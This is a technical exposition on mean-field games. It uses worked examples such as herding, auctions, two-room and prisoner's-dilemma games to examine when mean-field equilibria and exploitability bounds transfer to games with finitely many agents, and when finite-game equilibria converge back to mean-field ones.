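Both theorems are about worst cases, so the finite game may still have good approximate equilibria. Yardim and colleagues remark that the herding game has another policy, the same at every step, whose exploitability divided by $H$ is at most of order $\log N/H$. An agent could gain by deviating from this policy while the population is still tipping, but could gain almost nothing afterwards.

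Always choosing A in Left and Right has this property. Suppose everyone does so, with $\alpha=\beta=0.01$. An agent who switches to B collects an extra 0.01 each time for making the rarer choice, but loses the bet on its own side once the population leans clearly one way. The two exploitabilities then rank the policies in opposite orders:

| Choice in Left and Right, 20 steps | Mean-field exploitability | Exploitability with 1 million agents |
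|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0 | about 3.1 |
| Always choose A | 0.1 | about 0.02 |

An algorithm that minimises mean-field exploitability would reject the policy that works in the finite game, over a difference of 0.1. This happens because the population stays evenly split in the mean-field game, so betting on one's own side has no advantage and the small $\alpha$ term alone determines which policy the algorithm chooses.

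The failure also depends on where the population starts. An even split is an unstable equilibrium, so small deviations from it grow. If 70% of the agents start on the left on average, the same transition rule puts everyone on the left two steps later in the mean-field game. With 100 agents, the initial share on the left exceeds the 56.25% threshold more than 99% of the time, and then everyone is also on the left two steps later. The two populations follow almost the same path, even though the Lipschitz constant of the update map is as large as before. That constant is a maximum over all possible distributions, while the error depends on how differences grow near the flow that the population follows.

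This kind of instability is easy to detect by simulating $N$ agents who all follow the policy and comparing their distribution with the mean-field flow. This does not require computing a best response. Computing $E(\pi)$ more accurately would not reveal the instability, because that calculation assumes the population follows the mean-field flow exactly.

### Conditions that prevent amplification

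The simplest way to rule out these examples is to assume that transitions do not depend on the population, so that an imbalance has no effect on where any agent goes next. The convergence results for fictitious play make the same assumption.

Transitions can also depend on the population without requiring exponentially many agents, as long as the update map is non-expansive. Suppose the herding rule were $\omega(x)=x$, so that each agent in effect copies the side of a randomly chosen agent. An existing imbalance neither grows nor shrinks on average, and new chance errors accumulate, with a total variance that grows in proportion to the number of steps. In the 20-step game, an agent gains only about $55/N$ by always choosing A. With a million agents, the gain is about 0.000055, compared with 3.2 under the original rule.

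A short horizon helps even when the update map is strongly expansive, because the imbalance has little time to grow. Over four steps of the original herding game, 10,000 agents are enough to keep the gain at about 0.006. In discounted games, a small discount factor has the same effect, because the swings reach full size only after rewards are heavily discounted.

None of this is enough for agents who care about their long-run average reward, which gives no extra weight to early steps. In the original herding game, a finite population of any size eventually tips to one side and stays there. A deviator then gains 1/2 every two steps forever, so its average gain is 1/4 per step regardless of the population's size. The same happens even under the copying rule $\omega(x)=x$, where chance alone eventually puts everybody on one side after a number of steps of order $N$.

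A theorem for average rewards therefore has to prevent small effects from building up over unlimited time. Saldi (2019), in *Discrete-time average-cost mean-field games on Polish spaces*, uses two conditions from the theory of Markov chains:

- *Minorization:* whatever an agent's state and action and whatever the crowd is doing, there is some fixed minimum chance that its next state comes from one common distribution. Each such event erases the agent's past.
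- *Drift:* agents who are far out in the state space tend to move back, so the population can't spread out without limit. This matters only when the state space is unbounded.

Together with bounded, continuous costs, continuous transition probabilities and a compact set of actions, these conditions guarantee that a mean-field equilibrium exists. To guarantee that its policy also works among $N$ agents, Saldi further assumes that transitions do not depend on the population and that a small change in the population has a uniformly small effect on costs. For any $\varepsilon>0$, the policy is then an ε-Nash equilibrium once $N$ is large enough. Neither this theorem nor the one by Saldi, Başar and Raginsky for discounted costs gives a rate at which $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $N$ grows.

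Minorization and drift ensure that an agent using a given policy has a unique long-run distribution over states. Because transitions don't depend on the population, the agents also move independently. In the long run, the states of the other $N-1$ agents therefore look like $N-1$ independent draws from the equilibrium distribution, so the proof can apply the law of large numbers once for the whole infinite future instead of following errors from one step to the next. The resulting error bound holds for every deviating policy that depends only on the deviator's own current state.

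A variant of the herding game shows why the extra assumption about transitions matters. In this variant, the two sides are the only states, and in every round each agent picks a side at random with probability 10% and otherwise follows the herding rule. Each side then always has at least a 5% chance of being an agent's next state, so minorization holds. The drift condition also holds because there are only two states. But an imbalance still grows about sevenfold per round, until roughly 95% of the population is on one side. Agents would have to pick sides at random much more often to prevent this.

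This variant also contradicts a remark in Saldi's paper that drift and minorization give every policy exactly one stationary distribution. It has three: an even split, 95% on the left, and 95% on the right. The remark is correct when transitions do not depend on the population, which is the case the theorem about $N$ agents covers.

### Auctions and restrictions on policies

In the herding game, no policy could have kept the population near an even split. But the choice of policy can matter when the problem is a jump in the rewards or transitions, as in the one-shot example where option A is free only at an exact split. Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025) study such a case in *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*. They look for rules, such as auction formats or congestion charges, that lead a large population to a desirable equilibrium, and use a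 mean-field game to predict how the population will respond. The method is useful only if the predicted policy is also close to an equilibrium among $N$ agents.

For Lipschitz games, they obtain the usual bound of order $1/\sqrt N$. In their auction model, $N$ bidders compete over a series of rounds. In each round the auctioneer sells a limited number of identical goods to the highest bidders and breaks ties at random. Winners may drop out or return later, and the value they place on the goods can change between rounds. Auctions are harder than Lipschitz games because one bidder's success reduces the others' chances, so their outcomes are not independent even once the bids are fixed, and because the probability of winning can jump.

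In the mean-field version, if there are goods for a share $g$ of the population, a bid of $b$ wins with probability

$$\frac{g-(\text{share of bidders above }b)}{\text{share of bidders at }b},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose there are goods for 30% of the bidders, exactly 30% bid more than 0.5, and nobody bids 0.5. The formula then gives 0/0, which Corecco and colleagues treat as zero, so a single bidder who deviates to 0.5 never wins. In a finite auction, the number of higher bids fluctuates. About half the time it falls short of the number of goods, and then the deviator gets one of those left over. Its chance of winning is therefore close to one half however many bidders there are, while the mean-field calculation puts it at zero.

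Corecco and colleagues exclude this coincidence with a condition on policies that they call *no zero-dominance*. Under this condition, if the bids above a given level use up the whole supply, some bidders must also bid at that level. For such a policy, exploitability among $N$ bidders is at most the mean-field exploitability plus a term of order $1/\sqrt N$, even if the policy is not an equilibrium.

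Any policy that gives every possible bid a positive probability satisfies the condition. This includes every equilibrium of the game with an entropy bonus, however small the bonus. The experiments use a weight of 0.001 on the bonus. With 100 possible bids and four rounds, the bonus is worth at most 0.018 in total, while the goods can be worth almost 1 to a bidder. An equilibrium with the bonus is therefore within 0.018 of being an equilibrium of the auction without it, so the condition excludes little of practical interest.

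However, the constant in front of $1/\sqrt N$ depends on the policy and can be very large. Suppose the higher bids almost use up the supply and only one bidder in 10,000 bids 0.5. Changing the share of higher bids by 0.01 percentage points is enough to move the probability of winning at 0.5 from 0 to 1. If there are goods for 30% of the bidders, keeping chance fluctuations in that share below this level takes more than about 20 million bidders. A very small entropy bonus can produce such policies because it allows unprofitable bids to become very rare. Reducing the bonus brings the policy closer to an equilibrium of the original mean-field auction, but may increase the number of bidders needed for the guarantee.

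Corecco and colleagues also compared revenue in finite auctions with the mean-field prediction and found the two very close with only about 100 bidders. This result supports using the model to design auctions, but it does not measure how much a single bidder could gain by deviating.

Even without jumps, an error in one round can grow in the next if the values that bidders place on the goods respond strongly to the population. The bound for auctions is in general exponential in the number of rounds. According to Corecco and colleagues, it becomes polynomial, for example, when the policy gives every bid a positive probability and values either evolve independently of the population or respond to it in a non-expansive way.

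## Which agents and which deviations does the guarantee cover?

An ε-Nash equilibrium rules out gains larger than ε only for the deviations its definition allows. The definition of $E_N(\pi)$ allows only policies based on the time and the agent's own state, so an agent that can also watch the crowd or remember the past may gain more.

In the two-room example, each of 100 agents starts in the left or right room according to a fair coin flip, and the game lasts two steps. At each step, an agent receives a reward equal to the share of the population in the other room, then stays or crosses. Suppose the policy is to stay. In the mean-field game, each room holds exactly half the population, so staying and crossing give the same reward and exploitability is zero. It is also zero among 100 agents if the deviator knows only which room it is in, because its coin flip is independent of everybody else's.

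A deviator who can see the other 99 agents does better by crossing whenever most of them are in its own room. On average, the fuller room holds about four more of them than an even split would, so the deviator gains about 0.04. An agent who can't see the others can gain the same 0.04 by remembering its first reward, which is the share of the population in the other room, and working out the split from it.

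| What the deviator can use | Gain with 100 agents | Gain with 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time and its own state | 0 | 0 |
| The same, and its first reward | 0.040 | 0.0040 |
| Everyone's current state | 0.040 | 0.0040 |

A deviator who sees everyone's current state gains nothing from remembering the past if the others' policies depend only on the time and their own states. The current states then determine the probabilities of everything that follows.

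### Markov-Nash equilibria

In the model of Saldi and colleagues, an agent's policy can depend on its own past states and actions and on every empirical distribution so far. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by switching alone to any other such policy. They note that no general theory establishes that these equilibria exist when agents see only their own state and the empirical distribution, and that computing one becomes intractable as the number of agents grows.

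They therefore define a *Markov-Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain by switching to another policy based on the time and its own state. Their theorem for large $N$ gives an approximate equilibrium of this kind. In the mean-field game, a deviator loses nothing from the restriction to such policies, because the flow is known in advance and observing it adds no information.

In a finite game the restriction can matter, as the two rooms show, but often not by much. Take a game with a finite horizon, rewards between 0 and 1, and Lipschitz rewards and transitions. Let $v_h(s)$ be the most an agent in state $s$ can still earn against the mean-field flow. Whatever a deviator knows at step $h$, its expected reward at that step plus the expected value of $v_{h+1}$ at its next state exceeds $v_h(s_h)$ by at most

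$$\Big(L_R+\tfrac12L_P\,(H-h-1)\Big)\,\|\hat\mu_h-\mu^\pi_h\|_1.$$

Summing this over the game shows that even a deviator who sees everything earns at most the mean-field best-response reward plus a weighted sum of the crowd's errors $e_h$. The earlier bounds on $e_h$ still hold because the other agents follow $\pi$ and the deviator is only $1/N$ of the crowd. For a fixed game, the extra information therefore adds at most order $1/\sqrt N$ to the reward the deviator can earn, the same rate as in the table.

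### Policies that react to the crowd

*Risk-averse mean field games* allows the conforming agents to react to the crowd as well. Cheng and Jaimungal distinguish policies that depend on all N individual states, on an agent's own state and the empirical distribution, or on its own state alone. Their approximation results let every agent use the second kind, provided that its action probabilities vary continuously with the distribution. They support this condition by arguing that people who perceive the population imprecisely may be reluctant to change their behaviour drastically when the population changes slightly.

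Continuity matters for the conforming agents. Suppose everyone in the two-room game crosses whenever their room holds more than half the population. In the mean-field game, the split is exactly even and nobody moves. But if 51 of 100 agents start on the left, all 51 cross, and everyone ends up on the right and earns nothing. An agent who stayed on the left would have earned 0.99.

Cheng and Jaimungal prove that restricting the deviator in the same way, to continuous deviations, changes exploitability by at most an error that vanishes as $N$ grows. Roughly, this is because a best response to the mean-field flow does not depend on the current crowd, so it satisfies the restriction automatically, and its payoff is nearly as high as any deviation can achieve.

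In the original two-room example, where everyone else stays, suppose the deviator's probability of crossing can change no faster than the share of the other agents who are in its room. Its best policy is then to cross with probability equal to that share, which gains $1/(2N)$. With 100 agents, this is 0.005, compared with 0.040 for an unrestricted deviator. The restriction removes most of the gain, but both gains are small and go to zero as $N$ grows.

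### Ignoring rivals in unbounded markets

Economists have studied the same question for firms that compete over many years. In *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010) call a strategy *oblivious* if it depends only on a firm's own state, and *cognizant* if it also depends on the current distribution of its rivals' states. In a stationary equilibrium, every firm's strategy is oblivious. Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub study when a firm would gain almost nothing by switching to a cognizant strategy.

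If there are finitely many states and the payoffs and transition probabilities are continuous, then under some mild technical conditions a firm's gain from switching to any cognizant strategy goes to zero as the number of firms grows. This holds even if the firm picks a different strategy for each market size. The firm can start in any state, with its rivals' starting states drawn independently from the equilibrium distribution.

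If states can grow without limit, one rival may be large enough to matter by itself. In one of their examples, a firm's state is its product quality $x$, and its revenue is proportional to

$$\frac{(x+1)^\theta}{\text{average of }(y+1)^\theta\text{ over its rivals' qualities }y},$$

where $\theta$ measures how much consumers value quality. Suppose a firm has 100 rivals with quality 0, so that the average is 1. If one of them reaches quality 9,999 and $\theta=1$, the average rises to about 101 and the firm loses 99% of its revenue. It would be a mistake to ignore this rival just because it is only 1% of the population. With $\theta=\tfrac12$ the average rises to about 2, which still halves the firm's revenue.

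Very large rivals must therefore be rare in the equilibrium. Adlakha and colleagues require a *light tail*, meaning that the average of $\|x\|^p$ over the equilibrium distribution is finite, where the power $p$ depends on how strongly large rivals affect payoffs and transitions. In the quality example, $p=\theta$. They note that the approximation fails for some equilibria with heavier tails.

They also derive the light tail from the economics of the market. If $\theta<1$, each improvement in quality adds less revenue than the last, while investment costs the same, so firms that are far ahead stop investing and their quality depreciates. A stationary equilibrium then exists, and in every such equilibrium the gain from tracking rivals vanishes. If $\theta\ge1$, firms may keep growing and a stationary equilibrium may not exist. So without diminishing returns, the mean-field approximation may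 fail in markets that a few firms come to dominate.

### Average, maximum and conditional gains

Exploitability averages over starting states, so it can be small while one agent could still gain a lot by deviating, even if all the agents are identical and follow the same policy.

Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of starting in a remote location, where the policy collects 1 unit of reward less than a better policy would. The policy is optimal everywhere else, and where one agent starts does not affect the others. Before the starting states are drawn, each agent can expect to gain 0.01 by deviating, so $E_N(\pi)=0.01$. But an agent that starts in the remote location can gain 1. The chance that at least one of the 100 agents starts there is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

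| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Expected gain of one agent before it knows its starting state | 0.01 |
| Expected value of the largest gain among the 100 agents | 0.63 |
| Gain of an agent who starts in the remote location | 1 |

In the mean-field game, the gain conditional on a starting state is never negative, and $E(\pi)$ is its average, so the gain from starting state $s$ is at most $E(\pi)/\mu_0(s)$, where $\mu_0(s)$ is the probability of starting there. In the example, this bound is $0.01/0.01=1$, which equals the actual gain. The bound becomes looser as starting states become rarer, and it gives no information in a continuous space, where each starting state may have probability zero.

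### A guarantee for every starting state

For policies that are exact mean-field equilibria, Djete and Touzi measure how much an agent could gain by deviating, given its starting state, and take the maximum over agents. In their basic model, each agent acts once and then moves to a final state that depends on its starting state, its action, its own random noise and the population. The agent's payoff depends on the distribution of this final state given its starting state. A deviating agent may base its action on every agent's starting state.

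Whether the guarantee covers every starting state depends on how one very distant agent affects the game. Under the Wasserstein distance, moving one agent out of $N$ by a distance $r$ can change the population distribution by $r/N$. With 10,000 agents, one who starts 10,000 units away can change the distribution as much as a 1-unit move by the whole population.

Djete and Touzi's strongest result avoids this by assuming that final states are Lipschitz in the population under a capped distance, in which moving an agent more than 1 unit counts as moving it exactly 1 unit. Then, for any $\varepsilon$, with enough agents, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$, except from a set of starting states that has probability zero.

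The more usual assumption is a Lipschitz condition in the Wasserstein distance of order $p$, with $p$ between 1 and 2. This distance averages the $p$-th power of how far agents move, so an agent at distance $r$ contributes about $r^p/N$ to that average. Djete and Touzi therefore define an *(ε, δ)-Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent who starts within distance $N^\delta$ of the origin can gain more than $\varepsilon$, though agents who start further out may. Their theorem gives such an equilibrium for any $\delta<1/p$ and large enough $N$.

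Both versions also assume that:

- the Lipschitz constant is below 1, because the population distribution includes the final states themselves, so errors in it feed back into those states;
- the agents' starting states and actions approach their mean-field distribution, as they do if the starting states are independent draws;
- final states grow at most linearly with an agent's start and luck, and payoffs are continuous.

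The number of agents the weaker version leaves out depends on the tails of the starting distribution. Suppose $p=1$, there are 10,000 agents, and the chance of starting further than $r$ from the origin is $r^{-3/2}$ for $r\ge1$. With $\delta=0.5$, the limit on starting distance is 100, and about 10 agents start beyond it. With $\delta=0.9$, the limit is about 4,000, and there is only about a 4% chance that any agent starts beyond it. But an agent at the larger limit can shift the population distribution by 0.4, compared with 0.01 at the smaller one. The larger limit may therefore require many more agents to give the same $\varepsilon$, though the theorem gives no rate.

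The proof also needs payoffs to be *uniformly* continuous, so that the effect of a small error is limited equally at every starting state. The stated assumptions only require continuity. In one example, each agent has a stake $z$, which can be arbitrarily large, and a coin showing $+1$ or $-1$. The agent chooses a number $a$ between $-1$ and $1$ and receives $\tfrac12\,z\,a\,m$, where $m$ is the average of everyone's coins. In the mean-field game $m=0$, so choosing $a=0$ is optimal. Among $N$ agents, one who sees all the coins can gain about $0.4\,z/\sqrt N$. With 10,000 agents and a stake of 1,000, the gain is about 4, and for stakes of $N^{3/4}$ it grows with $N$. The game can still satisfy the stated assumptions with $p=1$, under which the theorem should cover these stakes.

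For games in continuous time, Djete and Touzi state the same two results under different assumptions, including bounded payoffs, bounded and Lipschitz drift, and noise that agents cannot control. They also note that on a compact state space, their uniform guarantee is no different from earlier ones. Finite state spaces are compact, so distant agents are not a concern in the finite-state games that most of the theory above covers. Rare starting states still matter in those games if the policy is only an approximate equilibrium.

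### Coalitions

None of these guarantees limits what agents can gain by deviating together. In the two-road example, the first road has a cost of 1 and the second has a cost equal to the share of the population using it. Everyone taking the second road is an exact Nash equilibrium for any $N$, because an agent who switches alone still has a cost of 1.

But suppose 10 out of 100 drivers agree that five of them will switch to the first road. Those five still have a travel time of 1, while the other five now have a travel time of 0.95. Nobody in the group is worse off, and its members save 0.025 each on average. In general, a group of $k$ drivers can save an average of $k/(4N)$ each by splitting evenly. For a group of fixed size, the average saving approaches zero as the population grows, but for a group that makes up a tenth of the population it is always 0.025.

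The bounds from the Lipschitz argument extend to coalitions, but with a larger error. If $k$ agents deviate together, they directly shift the population distribution by up to $2k/N$, which replaces the single deviator's $2/N$ in the recursion. In a fixed game, the error in the bound on each member's gain is of order $1/\sqrt N+k/N$. Among 10,000 agents, a coalition of 100 therefore adds an error of about the same order as chance does. An update map that amplifies errors also amplifies the coalition's influence.

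### Play after unlikely events

Low exploitability at the start of a game does not ensure that agents would want to keep following the policy after something unusual happens. In the two-room game, suppose 90 of the 100 agents start on the left. One of those agents then earns 0.10 at the second step by staying and 0.89 by crossing. If the policy is to stay however the agents are split, the agent can gain 0.79 by crossing instead. This gain has almost no effect on exploitability, because the chance of such a lopsided start is about $3\times10^{-17}$. The gain matters if something outside the model causes the split, such as a fire alarm in the other room.

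An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if it remains an equilibrium from every point the game could reach. In Fiechtner and Blanchet's index-trading model, the policies for the game with finitely many traders form a Nash equilibrium from every time and state, but the schedules from the mean-field game form an approximate equilibrium from one initial state, in which there are no holdings and no lingering price effects.

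The finite-game policies respond to the average inventory and to price impact, so if one trader buys unexpectedly, the others adjust. Under the mean-field schedules, the others keep trading as planned. The schedules are easier to use because traders don't have to observe the average inventory, but the schedules cannot correct for a large surprise.

The guarantee of Adlakha and colleagues has a similar limit. A firm may start from any state, but its rivals' starting states must be a typical sample from the equilibrium distribution. The guarantee does not apply, for example, if a recession has just halved product quality across the industry.

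### Risk-averse agents

End exploitability compares only overall scores, so it can miss careless play by a risk-averse agent. Suppose an agent minimises the average cost of its worst 10% of outcomes. With probability 10%, it incurs a cost of 10 whatever it does. Otherwise, it chooses between an action with cost 0 and one with cost 1. Its score is 10 with either action, so its end exploitability is zero even if it always chooses the action with cost 1. Total exploitability does count the expected loss of 0.9.

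Cheng and Jaimungal prove that total exploitability is at least as large as end exploitability. For risk-averse agents, total exploitability also gives more weight to losses at later steps. They consider it odd for an agent to stop optimising after a good start, and suggest either using total exploitability or giving some weight to the ordinary expected cost. If the agent in the example weighs its expected cost and its worst-case average equally, the costly action raises its score from 5.5 to 5.95, and end exploitability becomes 0.45.

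With any positive weight on expected cost, end exploitability is at least a fixed fraction of total exploitability, so one cannot be zero without the other. But the proven fraction shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. In a long game, a small end exploitability may therefore be weak evidence of how a risk-averse agent plays once things have gone well.

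## Do equilibria of finite games converge to mean-field equilibria?

Most of the results so far start from the mean-field game and show that a policy with low exploitability there is, under suitable conditions, an approximate Nash equilibrium among N agents. The converse question is whether every equilibrium of a large finite game is close to some mean-field equilibrium. If not, someone who computes every mean-field equilibrium of a market or a road network may still miss outcomes that the actual population could sustain.

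One case of the converse follows from the transfer inequality. Suppose all N agents follow the same policy $\pi_N$, which depends only on time and an agent's own state, and no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon_N$ by switching to another policy of this kind. The inequality works in both directions, so

$$E(\pi_N)\le\varepsilon_N+2a_N.$$

If both terms on the right go to zero, so does the mean-field exploitability. If the rewards and transitions are also continuous, the policies approach the set of mean-field equilibria.

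*Discrete Mean Field Games* (Doncel, Gast and Gaujal, 2019) proves a version of this for agents who move between finitely many states in continuous time. If transition rates are Lipschitz in the population distribution and costs are continuous, any sequence of such approximate equilibria with errors going to zero has a subsequence that converges to a mean-field equilibrium. The result is stated for subsequences because a game can have several equilibria, and the sequence might approach one of them for even N and another for odd N. Convergence is in a weak sense that averages over time, so policies that alternate faster and faster between two actions converge to a policy that picks each action half the time.

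The converse is harder to prove when agents can observe each other. The bounds on $a_N$ rely on a deviator shifting the population by only about $1/N$. But if the other agents' policies respond to the population, one deviation can change everyone's actions.

### Cooperation enforced by punishment

Doncel and colleagues give an example based on the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent is in one of two states, C (cooperate) or D (defect), and occasionally gets a chance to choose its state again. If $m_C$ and $m_D$ are the shares of agents in the two states, the cost per unit of time is $m_C+3m_D$ in C and $2m_D$ in D. The shares add up to 1, so the cost is always 1 higher in C than in D. In the mean-field game no agent can affect the shares, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose D. Once all agents are in D, each has a cost of 2 per unit of time, compared with 1 if they all cooperated.

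Cooperation can be an equilibrium among N agents. Suppose every agent chooses C as long as all agents are in C, and chooses D as soon as any agent is not. If one agent defects, the others then defect one after another as they get the chance to choose.

Take a cost at time $t$ to have weight $e^{-\beta t}$, with $\beta=\tfrac12$. Continued cooperation costs an agent $1/\beta=2$ in total. After a defection, the share of defectors at time $t$ is about $1-e^{-t}$ in a large population, so defecting costs

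$$\int_0^\infty 2\,(1-e^{-t})\,e^{-\beta t}\,dt=\frac{2}{\beta(\beta+1)}\approx2.67.$$

Defecting is therefore unprofitable, as it is for any $\beta$ below 1. In an infinite population of cooperators, a lone defector would make up zero percent of the population, so nobody would react and the defector would lose nothing from then on.

This equilibrium exists for every large N, and its cost stays at 2. If everyone starts in C, the mean-field equilibrium costs each agent about 3.33, so the mean-field game reproduces neither the behaviour nor its cost. The same mismatch occurs in repeated games where all agents move at once. The *folk theorem* says that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes by threatening to punish deviators, and Doncel and colleagues conclude that this result does not carry over to the mean-field limit.

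A fixed end date rules out cooperation in this game. Everyone prefers D at the last opportunity whatever has happened, so agents can't threaten to punish defection at the opportunity before it, and the same argument applies at every earlier opportunity. Doncel and colleagues make cooperation possible by adding a third state, P (punish). If everyone is in P, each agent loses 3 and would lose 4 in any other state, so punishing is an equilibrium. The agents cooperate for one unit of time and then switch to D. If anyone defects early, they all move to P for the rest of the game. With a long enough horizon, this is a Nash equilibrium among N agents, while in the mean-field game nobody ever chooses C in equilibrium.

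These equilibria are fragile in large populations because one agent in the wrong state triggers the threatened punishment, whatever the reason. If each of 10,000 agents switches to D by mistake once every 1,000 units of time on average, there are about ten mistakes per unit of time, and cooperation collapses almost immediately.

### Building one flow from N different policies

*Risk-averse mean field games* proves the converse for finite horizons and policies that respond continuously to the crowd, even when the N agents all behave differently. The proof starts by combining the N policies into one mean-field flow.

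Write $p^n_h(a\mid s,\mu)$ for the policy of agent $n$. Start the flow at $\xi_0=\mu_0$. Given $\xi_h$, let each agent act as if the population distribution were exactly $\xi_h$, and move independently of the others. If $q^n_h(s)$ is the resulting probability that agent $n$ is in state $s$ at step $h$, the flow is the average of these probabilities,

$$\xi_h(s)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N q^n_h(s).$$

The policy that goes with this flow is a weighted average of the individual policies:

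$$\bar\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_n q^n_h(s)\,p^n_h(a\mid s,\xi_h)}{\sum_n q^n_h(s)}.$$

The weights depend on how likely each agent is to be in state $s$. Take the three-step game with two rooms, where everyone starts on the left and earns the share of the population in the other room. Suppose 60 of 100 agents follow the rule "go to the right room and stay there" and 40 never move. After the first move, only the 40 who never move are on the left, so the average policy there is to stay. An unweighted average would have 60% of them cross, although none of them does.

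An infinite population that follows $\bar\pi$ reproduces the flow $\xi$, so $\bar\pi$ has a mean-field exploitability. To compare it with the exploitabilities of the N agents, let $v_h(s)$ be the most an agent can still earn against $\xi$ from state $s$, and let

$$\ell_h(s,a)=v_h(s)-R(s,a,\xi_h)-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,\xi_h)\,v_{h+1}(s')$$

be the loss from choosing action $a$ at step $h$ and playing optimally afterwards. Agent $n$ loses $\sum_{h,s,a}q^n_h(s)\,p^n_h(a\mid s,\xi_h)\,\ell_h(s,a)$ in total compared with a best response to the flow. Averaging over the agents turns $q^n_h(s)\,p^n_h(a\mid s,\xi_h)$ into $\xi_h(s)\,\bar\pi_h(a\mid s)$, so the average loss is exactly $E(\bar\pi)$.

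What remains is to replace each agent's loss against the flow with its actual exploitability among N agents. If the empirical distribution stays close to $\xi$, even when one agent deviates, this costs only a small error. Hence

$$E(\bar\pi)\le\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N E^n_N+\text{error},$$

where $E^n_N$ is the most agent $n$ can gain by deviating, even if it sees everyone's state. The empirical distribution of states and actions is also close to the flow on average. In the two-room example, the 60 movers could each gain 0.38 by staying on the left and the 40 stayers could gain nothing, an average of 0.228. The average policy has a mean-field exploitability of 0.24.

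For agents who maximise expected reward, exploitability in the finite game and in the mean-field game differ by at most the error term. An equilibrium of the finite game therefore corresponds to a flow with low mean-field exploitability, and the bound holds at a given N, without taking a limit. The flow may still be far from any exact mean-field equilibrium, because low exploitability alone doesn't guarantee closeness.

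For risk-averse agents, the theorem uses total exploitability, and only the inequality above still holds. The theorem also requires that randomising between actions is never worse than the average of the actions' scores. Cheng and Jaimungal give an example in which the result fails without this condition. Each agent picks one of two places and incurs a cost equal to the share of the population there, plus a penalty for randomising equal to the entropy of its choice. With an even number of agents, sending half to each place without randomising is an exact Nash equilibrium. The average of these policies chooses each place with probability one half, which incurs a penalty of about 0.69, although none of the agents incurs one. No policy in the mean-field version has an exploitability below 0.69, so the game has no mean-field equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy.

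### Why policies have to be continuous

The error term depends on how sharply the agents' policies respond to changes in the population distribution. Cheng and Jaimungal allow any policies that satisfy a common bound on this response, and the error goes to zero as N grows with that bound held fixed. Continuity keeps each agent's behaviour close to what it would be against $\xi$, and prevents one agent's deviation from causing a large reaction in the others.

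Their example of what happens without such a limit has two states, 0 and 1, and three times. Everyone starts in state 0 and can move to state 1 after the first or second time, but cannot move back. An agent in state 1 at the second time receives a reward of 1. At the third time, every agent receives a penalty of ten times the share of the population in its own state.

All agents follow the same policy. They stay in state 0 at first. If state 1 is still empty at the second time step, each agent flips a coin to decide whether to move there. But if even one agent has already moved, all the others move too, and everyone receives a penalty of 10.

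| | 100 agents | Mean-field game |
|---|---|---|
| Net cost of following the policy | 5.05 | 5 |
| Net cost of moving to state 1 early | 9 | 4 |

In the finite game, moving early increases an agent's payoff by 1 but reduces its payoff at the end by almost 5, so the policy is an exact Nash equilibrium. In the mean-field game, a single early mover doesn't affect the crowd, which still splits evenly, so the agent gains 1. For every N, the average exploitability among N agents is therefore zero while the mean-field exploitability is 1, so the error term must be at least 1 for this policy.

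The policy becomes continuous if the probability of moving rises gradually from 1/2 to 1 as the share of early movers goes from 0 to $1/N$, but its slope is then $N/2$, which grows with the population. If the slope can't exceed 5, an early mover among 100 agents raises the others' probability of moving by at most 5 percentage points. The early mover's final cost then goes up by only about 0.5, and it gains 0.5 overall. With a slope of 5, the threat stops deterring early moves at about 50 agents.

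### Open-loop and closed-loop equilibria

Another way to rule out punishment is to restrict what agents can respond to. In an *open-loop* equilibrium, each agent chooses its actions as a function of time, the starting states and the random shocks. One agent's deviation doesn't change any of these, so the others act as before. In a *closed-loop* equilibrium, actions depend on the agents' actual states, which a deviation changes.

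In *On the connection between symmetric N-player games and mean field games*, Fischer (2017) proves convergence for open-loop approximate equilibria over a finite horizon, when agents move continuously through space and choose how to steer. Earlier rigorous results mostly concerned stationary games with long-run average costs. Fischer's theorem requires the limiting population flow to be deterministic, which is a strong condition. It holds if the agents' strategies are independent draws from one distribution. Exact equilibria with this property do not exist in general, but approximate ones do if the action set is compact and the model's coefficients are bounded.

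Daniel Lacker removed this condition in 2016. Without it, the limits of open-loop equilibria solve the mean-field game in a weaker sense, in which the flow may be random.

For closed-loop equilibria, the first comprehensive result came from Cardaliaguet, Delarue, Lasry and Lions, who used the *master equation*. An ordinary mean-field solution gives the value of each state along one flow. The master equation describes a function $U$ that gives the value of each state for every possible population distribution, including those that would arise only after something unexpected. In discrete time its counterpart would be

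$$U_h(s,\mu)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a,\mu)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,\mu)\,U_{h+1}(s',\mu')\Big],$$

where $\mu'$ is tomorrow's distribution when everyone plays the equilibrium from $\mu$. If $U$ varies smoothly with $\mu$, one agent's move changes the others' values, and so their incentives, by only about $1/N$. Inserting the empirical distribution into $U$ then nearly solves the equations for the game with N agents.

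When this method works, it gives convergence, explicit error bounds, and a description of the random fluctuations around the limit. But it requires a unique mean-field equilibrium, since otherwise "the equilibrium from $\mu$" is ambiguous, and $U$ has been proved smooth only for fairly restricted games.

*On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game* (Lacker, 2018) proves a convergence result without either requirement. Each agent's position drifts at a rate that depends on its action and the crowd, and is also subject to its own independent noise. The result assumes that drift and rewards are bounded and continuous, that the set of actions is compact and convex, and that a further convexity condition holds, which it does, for example, when drift is linear in the action and rewards are concave in it. For any sequence of approximate closed-loop equilibria whose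 errors vanish as N grows, the population flows have convergent subsequences, and every limit is a mean-field equilibrium in the weaker sense, possibly with a random flow.

The theorem doesn't require policies to be continuous, and it even allows agents to respond to everyone's entire past. The punishment examples don't contradict it, because in those examples an agent's state reveals its choice exactly. In Lacker's model, the state also depends on noise, so other agents can't tell whether an agent that drifted left chose to or was moved by chance.

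Any rule for detecting deviators produces false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 1% of conforming agents in each game, a population of 1,000 has about ten false alarms per game. A collective punishment triggered by any alarm would occur in nearly every game, whether or not anyone had deviated, so it would deter nobody.

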